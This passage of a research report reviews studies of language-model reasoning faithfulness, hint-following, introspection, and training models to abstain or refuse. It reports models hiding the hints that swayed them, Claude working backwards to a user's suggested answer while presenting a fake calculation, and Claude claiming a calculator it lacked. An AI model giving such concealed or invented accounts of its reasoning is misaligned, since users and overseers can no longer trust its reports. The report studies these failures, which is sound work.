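This seems to depend on the question the model is asked. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They looked for the final answer at successive points in the reasoning by probing the model's activations and by interrupting it to demand an answer. They also had another model check whether the text so far indicated an answer.

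On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before a reader could tell the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose. A difference near zero means the answer became clear in the text about as fast as it became detectable inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a gap remained even on the hard questions.

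Some of the apparent deliberation was real. Sudden realisations and changes of course appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also found a large shift. On easy questions, though, the text could read as if the model were still deciding after its answer was already available. That misleads a reader about when the model reached the answer, but the individual steps may still be true. The study didn't measure whether they were.

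### What strong and weak beliefs do to reasoning

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on settled answers. It measures how strongly a model favoured an answer before any reasoning, and how that preference related to the reasoning and the final choice.

For each option in a multiple-choice question, they averaged the log-probabilities that the model gave to the option's tokens, then rescaled the averages into probabilities $P(A_i)$ that add up to 1. They call this distribution the model's "belief" and measure its strength by its entropy, scaled to run from 0 (all the probability on one option) to 1 (an even split). If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, the entropy is about 0.12, which is a strong belief. Probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give an entropy of about 0.92, which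 is a weak belief. In this report's terms, a strong belief means the can-answer signal is on, even if the model favours a wrong answer.

The detailed analysis covers Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. When the model's belief was strong, reasoning rarely changed whether its answer was right or wrong. The reasoning was also shorter, with more explanation of the favoured option and less argument against the others. Reasoning slightly lowered the model's overall accuracy on CommonsenseQA, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on a set of algebra problems.

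Wan and colleagues then separated two kinds of failure by having four more advanced models vote on which option each piece of reasoning supported. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, the main failure was that its reasoning supported a wrong option. When its belief was weak, it more often chose an option that its reasoning did not support, which the researchers call unfaithfulness. They conclude that reasoning tends to leave the answer unchanged when beliefs are strong, and that unfaithfulness is more common when beliefs are weak.

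That goes against the idea that a settled answer makes reasoning unfaithful, but "unfaithful" here means only that the reasoning and the answer disagree. A one-sided argument for a wrong answer counts as faithful even if the model made up every premise. Strong beliefs might therefore produce fewer mismatches but more false reasons. The researchers didn't check whether individual statements were true, so their results can't show whether this happens.

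They also tested how firmly models held their beliefs by giving one model another's reasoning. They used cases where the reasoning contained enough information to answer the question but contradicted the receiving model's first choice. The table shows how often the receiving model followed the reasoning.

| Questions | Model reading the reasoning | Strong belief | Middling belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
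| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Even with strong beliefs, the models followed reasoning that contradicted those beliefs in 38% to 51% of cases. An answer can therefore be more or less settled, as was also the case in Cox and colleagues' tests with misleading reasoning.

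Supplying the relevant facts weakened the effect of prior beliefs in some models. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the model had to recall the facts, and by 7.4 points when the prompt supplied them. Llama3-8B also gained more when given the facts, but OLMo2-7B gained slightly less.

A different measure also links unfaithfulness with uncertainty. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, mapped which earlier steps logically support each step of the reasoning and the final answer. They then calculated how much the model's predictions depended on those supporting steps ($D_2$) and how much they depended on other earlier text ($D_1$):

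$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

If an answer follows logically from steps 2 and 4, but the wording of step 3 also makes the model more likely to give it, the influence of step 3 counts towards $D_1$. On maths problems and multi-step questions, this kind of unfaithfulness at the final answer was consistently higher when the model was less certain, but it had no consistent link with whether the answer was right. The measure detects hidden dependence on earlier text, so an answer that rests entirely on a false step could still score as faithful.

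### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually can't see what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed authority, which changed models' answers but went unmentioned in their written explanations. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short Claude models' reasoning or inserted mistakes into it, and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied greatly by task. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models, counting only cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

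*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this test to 12 open reasoning models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of influenced cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

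The kind of hint mattered a good deal. The percentages of all runs in this table follow from Young's counts.

| What the hint claimed | Answer switched, among all runs | Hint unacknowledged, among switched answers | Switched without acknowledgement, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 11% | 65% | 7% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 34% | 46% | 16% |
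| Data attached to the question gives it as the answer | 26% | 30% | 8% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 47% | 22% | 11% |
| Someone obtained it through unauthorised access | 54% | 21% | 11% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge being swayed by the claim that they had chosen the option before, but that claim rarely changed their answers. The professor's opinion produced the most unacknowledged switches overall. As with invented facts, which case is worst depends on what the count is divided by.

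The measured rate also depends heavily on the definition of acknowledgement. A second classification method, which counted certain key phrases as acknowledgement, raised the overall rate to 82.6%. It raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%, presumably because the models often mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as their reason. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of influential hints in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

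People who read only a model's final reply are less likely to learn that it mentioned the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final replies. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so some replies may have contained no reasons.

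How openly a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is misleading. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Does a hint settle the answer before the reasoning?

Hint studies can show that a model's stated reasoning left out a cause of its answer, but not when that cause took effect. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for the hint's effect inside three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept its own answer despite the hint, and "aligned" if it chose the hinted option with or without the hint. A motivated response can look just like an aligned one from the text alone.

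The most effective hint was a reply placed in the conversation as if the model had already given it, followed by a request to explain the reasoning. Models followed hints least often on algebra problems and more often on questions about everyday knowledge. Among responses that never mentioned the hint, a probe applied before any reasoning distinguished motivated responses from all others with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82. It separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5 nano, which read the complete reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for Llama.

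Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could recover which option the hint had favoured. In one layer of Qwen-3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the probe could also recover the hint when the model rejected it, so recovering the hint doesn't prove that it determined the answer.

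The early probe may detect that the model is unsure of its answer and therefore easy to sway, rather than that the answer is already settled. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models that stated lower confidence were more likely to follow a misleading suggestion. But when the instructions told Claude to use its own knowledge, it often followed such suggestions while stating high confidence.

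*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's confidence in its final answer after each step of reasoning, to see whether settled answers and unacknowledged hints go together. Ordinary chat models ended with a different answer than they started with in 25% of cases, and models trained by reinforcement learning to reason did so in 24%. The figure was 65% for smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

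Settled answers and invented reasons didn't reliably go together. In two of the smaller models, confidence in a hinted answer often rose during reasoning that never acknowledged the hint, so the reasoning helped produce the answer but left out its cause. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, confidence in the hinted answer was high and fairly stable from the beginning, even when the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Steady confidence doesn't prove that the reasoning is empty justification, because a model may consider alternatives and then confirm its first choice.

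### Working backwards from a user's answer

One of Anthropic's examples combines a settled answer, an omitted cause and a false step. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a maths problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. The user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Claude's next step after finding the cosine would be to multiply it by 5, and it gave the cosine as 0.8, exactly the value that leads to 4. (The true cosine is about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees.)

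The map of Claude's internal features showed that it got 0.8 by combining the user's suggested answer, 4, with the upcoming multiplication by 5. When the researchers weakened the features involved, the response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one. Claude had worked backwards to get 0.8, but its written steps presented the number as the result of a calculation.

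Claude also made up a method when asked for the same cosine without a suggested answer. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude actually calculated the root, and changing the user's suggestion didn't change its final answer.

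In these examples, Claude fabricated reasoning only when it couldn't do the calculation, whether or not an answer was already settled. It made up a step to match the suggested answer if there was one, and a procedure if there wasn't. The researchers chose these examples because their method worked well on them, so we can't tell from them how common either behaviour is.

### Accounts that models give of their own workings

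A model can also give a false account of how it reached a correct answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Inside the model, one set of features produced a rough estimate of the sum, around 92, while another computed that the last digit was 5, since 6 and 9 make 15. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

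The researchers attribute the mismatch to Claude learning to add numbers separately from learning to explain how. Its explanations imitate the ones people write, and nothing in training ensures that they describe the circuits that do the adding. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were similarly wrong about why they chose their stockings.

Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether models can ever report on their internal states accurately. Researchers obtained a pattern of activity for a concept, such as "bread", by comparing the model's activations when it was asked about that word with its average activations for other words. They then added the pattern to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

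With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one, so some of the successful reports depended on the model's internal state. Other details in a successful report could still be made up, such as a description of the injected thought as unnaturally intense. When the question didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, its responses suggested introspection in only 2 of 50 trials.

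In another of these experiments, which bears more directly on invented reasons, the researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote its reply themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". They then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When they added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations before the reply, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect.

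The word was in the conversation with or without the added pattern, so having an answer to defend was not enough to make Claude invent a reason. Claude explained the answer as its own when its earlier activations made the word look intended. The added pattern therefore acted much like the misleading signal in false familiarity.

Researchers disagree about how much such reports amount to introspection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) presents evidence that models may only be detecting an anomaly, since they can't reliably distinguish interference with their activations from a change in the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers removed the injected pattern before asking about it, and the responses of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still carried information about whether they had injected a concept and which one. Their explanation is that the pattern leaves a trace,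 which the model reads when it answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports finding internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where it says the injection occurred. Detecting an injected pattern is much easier than explaining how one added two numbers.

### Do invented reasons follow the same pattern as invented facts?

They do, in part. When a model's signal that it can answer is weak, it generally gives more wrong answers per question, and more answers that don't match the reasoning that should support them. When a model is confident but wrong, its written reasoning tends to argue for the wrong answer, so misplaced confidence affects which reasons it gives. However, none of these studies measured a model's belief before it reasoned and then checked whether every reason was true in ordinary, unsteered answers, so there is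 no reliable figure for how often models make up reasons when the answer is settled compared with when it isn't.

A model can know an answer without knowing how it reached it. A strong signal that Claude can add 36 and 59, which it did correctly, doesn't show whether Claude can report how it did the addition. Claude has learned a lot about how people add and probably very little about how its own circuits do it, so its false account may be a kind of false familiarity, in which it describes a well-known method in place of a process it can't describe. Measuring Claude's confidence in the sum or checking the sum against an answer key wouldn't reveal that the account is false.

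## Does training a model to say "I don't know" remove these errors?

Developers can check many factual answers against an answer key, so they can train a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. This removes many errors, but mostly those the model makes with low confidence, so a larger share of the remaining errors occurs when the model seems confident.

### Facts seen only once

Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that it leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true. They use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. They then consider how well it would sort an even mix of valid statements and random errors:

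$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the classifier can do no better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the second term is tiny. A calibrated model that gives a date will therefore almost always be wrong.

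Another theorem implies that, for facts that follow no pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model can memorise a fact from a single example, so the errors need not be about the facts that appeared once. The theorem uses those facts to estimate how many others never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species seen only once, there is about a one-in-five chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet in the notebook.

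The theorem therefore concerns missing facts. A calibrated model should have low confidence in the errors the theorem predicts, because it spreads its probability over many possible dates. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The theorem doesn't explain why models make errors when they know the answer, or why they invent references to publications even though other texts usually mention real publications many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are less reliable than databases for storing such information. The bound applies only while the model stays calibrated, so later training can reduce these errors.

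### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its grading instructions an "I don't know" could still score below an answer with factual errors.

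They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the ordinary questions and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only right answers earn credit.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

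On the ordinary questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better. The two models could answer about the same number of questions correctly, so the difference in their error rates came almost entirely from GPT-5-mini declining to answer. By declining, it avoided nearly ten wrong answers for every right answer it gave up. But 57% of the answers it did give were wrong.

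### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. Developers often use it to improve reasoning, with a reward that, like the tests, gives credit only for right answers. If incentives cause guessing, this training should make models decline to answer less often.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in this way on competition maths problems. After training, all four declined fewer unanswerable questions on each of three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

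To reverse the effect, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key condition. The model earned the reward on these problems only if it replied "I don't know". The table compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after each kind of training.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
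|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable SelfAware questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K problems right | 90% | 85% |
| AMC 2023 contest problems right | 57% | 50% |

After the same training, the smallest model declined to answer only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. To learn to decline them, it needed a training mix with 30% unanswerable problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems also reduced accuracy more. With half the problems unanswerable, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

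Shi and colleagues gave a model no reward for declining a solvable problem that it would get wrong, so the training taught models to spot faulty questions rather than gaps in their own knowledge. This is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The SelfAware result is also hard to interpret. Its unanswerable questions are recognisable from their wording, and the tests included no answerable questions about general facts, so a model could have scored 100% by declining every question outside maths.

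Other researchers agree about the cause. *KARL* (2026) reports that standard rewards for correct answers tend to increase confidence and reduce abstention, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that they discourage declining to answer on every kind of training question. In AbstentionBench, the effect was large for two models but only one or two points for the Tülu models.

Later methods also reward declining when information is missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* gives models a higher reward for stopping once they detect the missing information, instead of adding redundant reasoning. This raised abstention without reducing accuracy on answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline and ask for clarification. This model declined unanswerable questions more often than a 32-billion-parameter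 model that was only given examples in its prompt.

### When answering pays

A different scoring rule can make declining worthwhile. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has a positive expected score when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The best policy is therefore to answer only when confidence exceeds $t$, assuming confidence matches the chance of being right.

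With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At a confidence of 0.8, the expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so answering is better than declining. At 0.7, it is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so declining is better. Scoring by accuracy alone is the case $t = 0$, where guessing is better than declining if there is any chance of being right. C. K. Chow published the general rule in 1970.

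### Which errors are left?

In this invented example, a perfectly calibrated model faces 1,000 questions and follows the rule with $t = 0.75$.

| Confidence | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 | Answers |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 | Answers |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 | Declines |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 | Declines |

If the model had to answer everything, it would give 320 wrong answers, 60 of them (19%) with confidence above the threshold. Letting it decline removes the other 260 wrong answers, along with 140 right ones. The share of wrong answers given above the threshold therefore rises from 19% to 100%, but the model is no more likely to make things up when it is confident. Its error rate on the 600 questions above the threshold is 10% in both cases.

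Errors are therefore concentrated where models think they can answer partly because abstention has removed errors elsewhere. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some errors at 80% or 95% confidence, so researchers who looked only at the 60 remaining errors might wrongly blame misplaced confidence for all of them. Overconfidence adds to these errors. If the model were right only 70% of the time when it was 95% confident, it would make 120 errors at that confidence level instead of 20, and the rule would remove none of them.

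Real models seem to filter their answers by confidence rather than by correctness. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* took the output of a correctness probe and removed the part that two measures of confidence could explain. The remainder predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC 0.51), so a sign of error that doesn't also lower confidence seems to have no effect on whether the model declines. Confidence wasn't the only influence, since other information in the activations still predicted abstention well after controlling for confidence (AUROC 0.77). *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches the related conclusion in its title, which would make it hard for a model to filter out wrong answers it is committed to.

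Training could do more than apply a threshold, because it can also change the model's confidence and its answers.

### Fine-tuning on questions the model got wrong

In *R-Tuning*, an early method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its replies with the answer key. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" to the questions it had got right and "I am unsure" to the others. Confident and hesitant errors got the same label, so the method could in principle reduce both.

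Models trained to say "I don't know" were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer. The original models had also done well on those questions, which suggests that the trained models were choosing questions they could already answer. The trained models' confidence usually separated right from wrong answers better than that of models with ordinary fine-tuning, but LLaMA-7B's did so slightly worse on new subjects from one collection of factual questions.

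*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later found a larger loss of right answers. It tested a version of this training that replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" whenever a model had failed a training question 256 times. Across four question collections, this cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from an average of 61% of questions to 11%, and its right answers from 23% to 10%. On GSM8K's school maths problems, a model trained this way declined to answer 91% of the questions and got 2% right, down from 83% before training.

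### Separate scores for right, declined and wrong answers

Wei and colleagues' own method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the rule above, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when confidence is above 50%. The model tries each question several times, and training favours the replies that score above the average for that question. It therefore favours right answers if there are any, and "I don't know" if all the other replies are wrong.

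The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B over the four collections when the model had no access to documents. The last two columns are calculated from Wei and colleagues' figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| 1 for right, −1 for anything else | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
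| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

R-Tuning made this model decline much more often, but the answers it still gave were no more reliable than before, so it was withholding right and wrong answers at about the same rate. With TruthRL, the model withheld mostly wrong answers. When the reward treated declining as an error, the model stopped declining altogether, as expected.

Changing the reward for declining moves the threshold. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and declining $r$, answering pays when $p > (1+r)/2$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same adjustable reward. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG, the collection they used for training, with documents supplied:

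| Reward for declining | Threshold by the formula | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The first increase removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of right ones. The second removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of right ones. As the model declines more often, the answers it withholds are increasingly likely to be right.

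Wei and colleagues also report that confident errors fell. When they grouped the model's outputs by confidence, a smaller share were wrong in each group, including the most confident, even though TruthRL made the model more confident overall. A fixed threshold could not do this. But the outputs include "I don't know" replies, which also became more confident. Adding many such replies to a high-confidence group lowers its *share* of errors even if the number of errors stays the same.

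Part of the improvement came from better answers. On questions that offer candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. The share of questions the model declined to answer rose by only about 4 points, while the share it answered correctly rose by about 19. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separates better answering from withholding by counting errors that training corrected, right answers that it spoiled, and errors that the model now withheld. It also compares TruthRL with a good method for withholding doubtful answers without abstention training, when both answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions. The two were about equally good at choosing which answers to withhold, but TruthRL made fewer errors because its answers were better.

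### Heavier penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, kept the score at 1 for a right answer and 0 for declining, but varied the penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer. The confidence threshold for answering is then $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or about 91% for a penalty of 10. For each penalty, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition math problems.

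| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by about one percentage point. Raising the penalty to 10 avoided another 3.5 points of wrong answers but lost about 25 points of right ones, or about seven right answers for each error avoided. That is worthwhile only where a mistake does a lot of harm. If the model was following the threshold, it was more than 91% confident in the errors that remained, but Mohamadi and colleagues don't report its confidence in them.

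On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made a smaller model decline everything. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 of training, but only 10% by step 300. Some of the remaining abstentions were also unnecessary. The accuracy of the model trained with a penalty of 1 rose from 77.5% to 92.5% when the researchers repeated the question each time it declined.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the collapse. Suppose "I don't know" always earns a reward of $b$, a right answer earns $r$, and the model's attempts succeed with probability $p$. Training initially favours answering if $pr > b$ and declining if $pr < b$. In their experiments, which included school maths problems, no run that started with $pr$ above $b$ ended in collapse. When $pr$ started below $b$, the model had to improve before it stopped trying,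 because without attempts it had little chance to learn. A very heavy penalty for wrong answers could also make a model stop trying if it still makes many mistakes.

### Prompts that state the scoring

Developers could also tell a model how its answers will be scored, without retraining it. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 leading models on maths, medical and science questions, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. But when Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring on SimpleQA, four leading models declined more often almost every time the confidence threshold for answering rose. SimpleQA's questions are more obscure, which may have made the models less sure of their answers. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, they still guessed so much that all four would have scored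 higher by declining every question.

In I-CALM, Zong and colleagues ask the model for its confidence, offer it 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, and add principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. By the formula above, the model should answer when it is more than 70% confident. The table gives results on PopQA. Its first two columns, calculated from Zong and colleagues' figures, show wrong answers as a share of all questions.

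| Model | Wrong, plain question | Wrong, I-CALM | Right answers withheld | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 20% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44% | 23% | 12% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 23% | 20% | 49% |

The prompts cut wrong answers by about half or more, but the models also withheld 12% to 20% of the right answers they could have given. Simply asking a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain was much less selective. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its right answers, and Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions.

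Zong and colleagues observed the selection effect directly in GPT-5 mini. As they added the parts of the prompt, wrong answers with low and medium confidence became less common among the answers it gave, but confident errors remained. The less confident errors instead appeared among the best guesses it made after declining, which were mostly wrong and often had a confidence near 30%. A calibrated model that answered only when it was more than 70% confident would be right more than 70% of the time, but none of the three models was.

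The models also didn't weigh the points as the formula assumes. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 left the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong at about 42%. Raising the reward for declining to 40 points cut that share to about 29%, though at that reward the model should never have answered.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the confidence signal itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and earns

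$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confident error costs the most. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 99% earns only about 0.21. Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true probability.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the needed passages so that the model often lacked information it needed to answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

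| | Original model | Rewarded for right answers only | Also rewarded for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, AUROC of stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other collections, right | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other collections, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other collections, AUROC of stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

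The middle column fits what we would expect from a model that reports almost 100% confidence in every answer. On HotpotQA, 63% of its answers were right, its calibration error was 0.37 (the gap between 63% and 100%), and its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the other collections, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than in the original model.

As well as lowering ratings, the calibration reward raised the AUROC, so wrong answers more often received lower ratings than right ones. The model also less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin had found models doing when they rated rival answers. This training therefore reduces confident errors by making the model less confident in its wrong answers, so a confidence threshold can catch more of them.

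The method doesn't reduce wrong answers unless someone adds a threshold for withholding low-confidence answers, because the model otherwise answers every question. With an AUROC of 0.69, a threshold would still miss some errors and withhold some right answers.

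## What follows for training models to refuse harmful requests?

Developers also train models to decline some requests that they could answer. A model may have all the information a user wants for committing a crime, so its can-answer signal can be correctly on, but it should still decline. Below, *abstention* means declining for lack of a sound answer, and *refusal* means declining because an answer could do harm. If the same parts of a model produce both, training that changes one may change the other.

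### How a harmful request leads to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model refused, although it would write one for either product alone. Its refusal therefore had to depend on the danger of the combination, not just on a suspicious word.

To see how such refusals arise more generally, the researchers used estimates of how features influence each other across all prompts, along with maps for 200 harmful requests. Some features respond to particular dangers, such as back doors in computer systems, and are active mostly in ordinary text. These strengthen general "harmful request" features, which are active when a user asks an assistant for something harmful and lead to a refusal. When the researchers trained their stand-in on pretraining text alone, it contained very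 few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining and later training connects them to refusal.

Claude's "can't answer" features, by contrast, are active by default, so Claude abstains when it doesn't recognise a name. It answers a harmful request, however, if it fails to recognise the danger.

### One mechanism or several?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. Later research found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that regions of up to five dimensions control refusal, and Lindsey and colleagues found several loose groups of refusal features in Claude.

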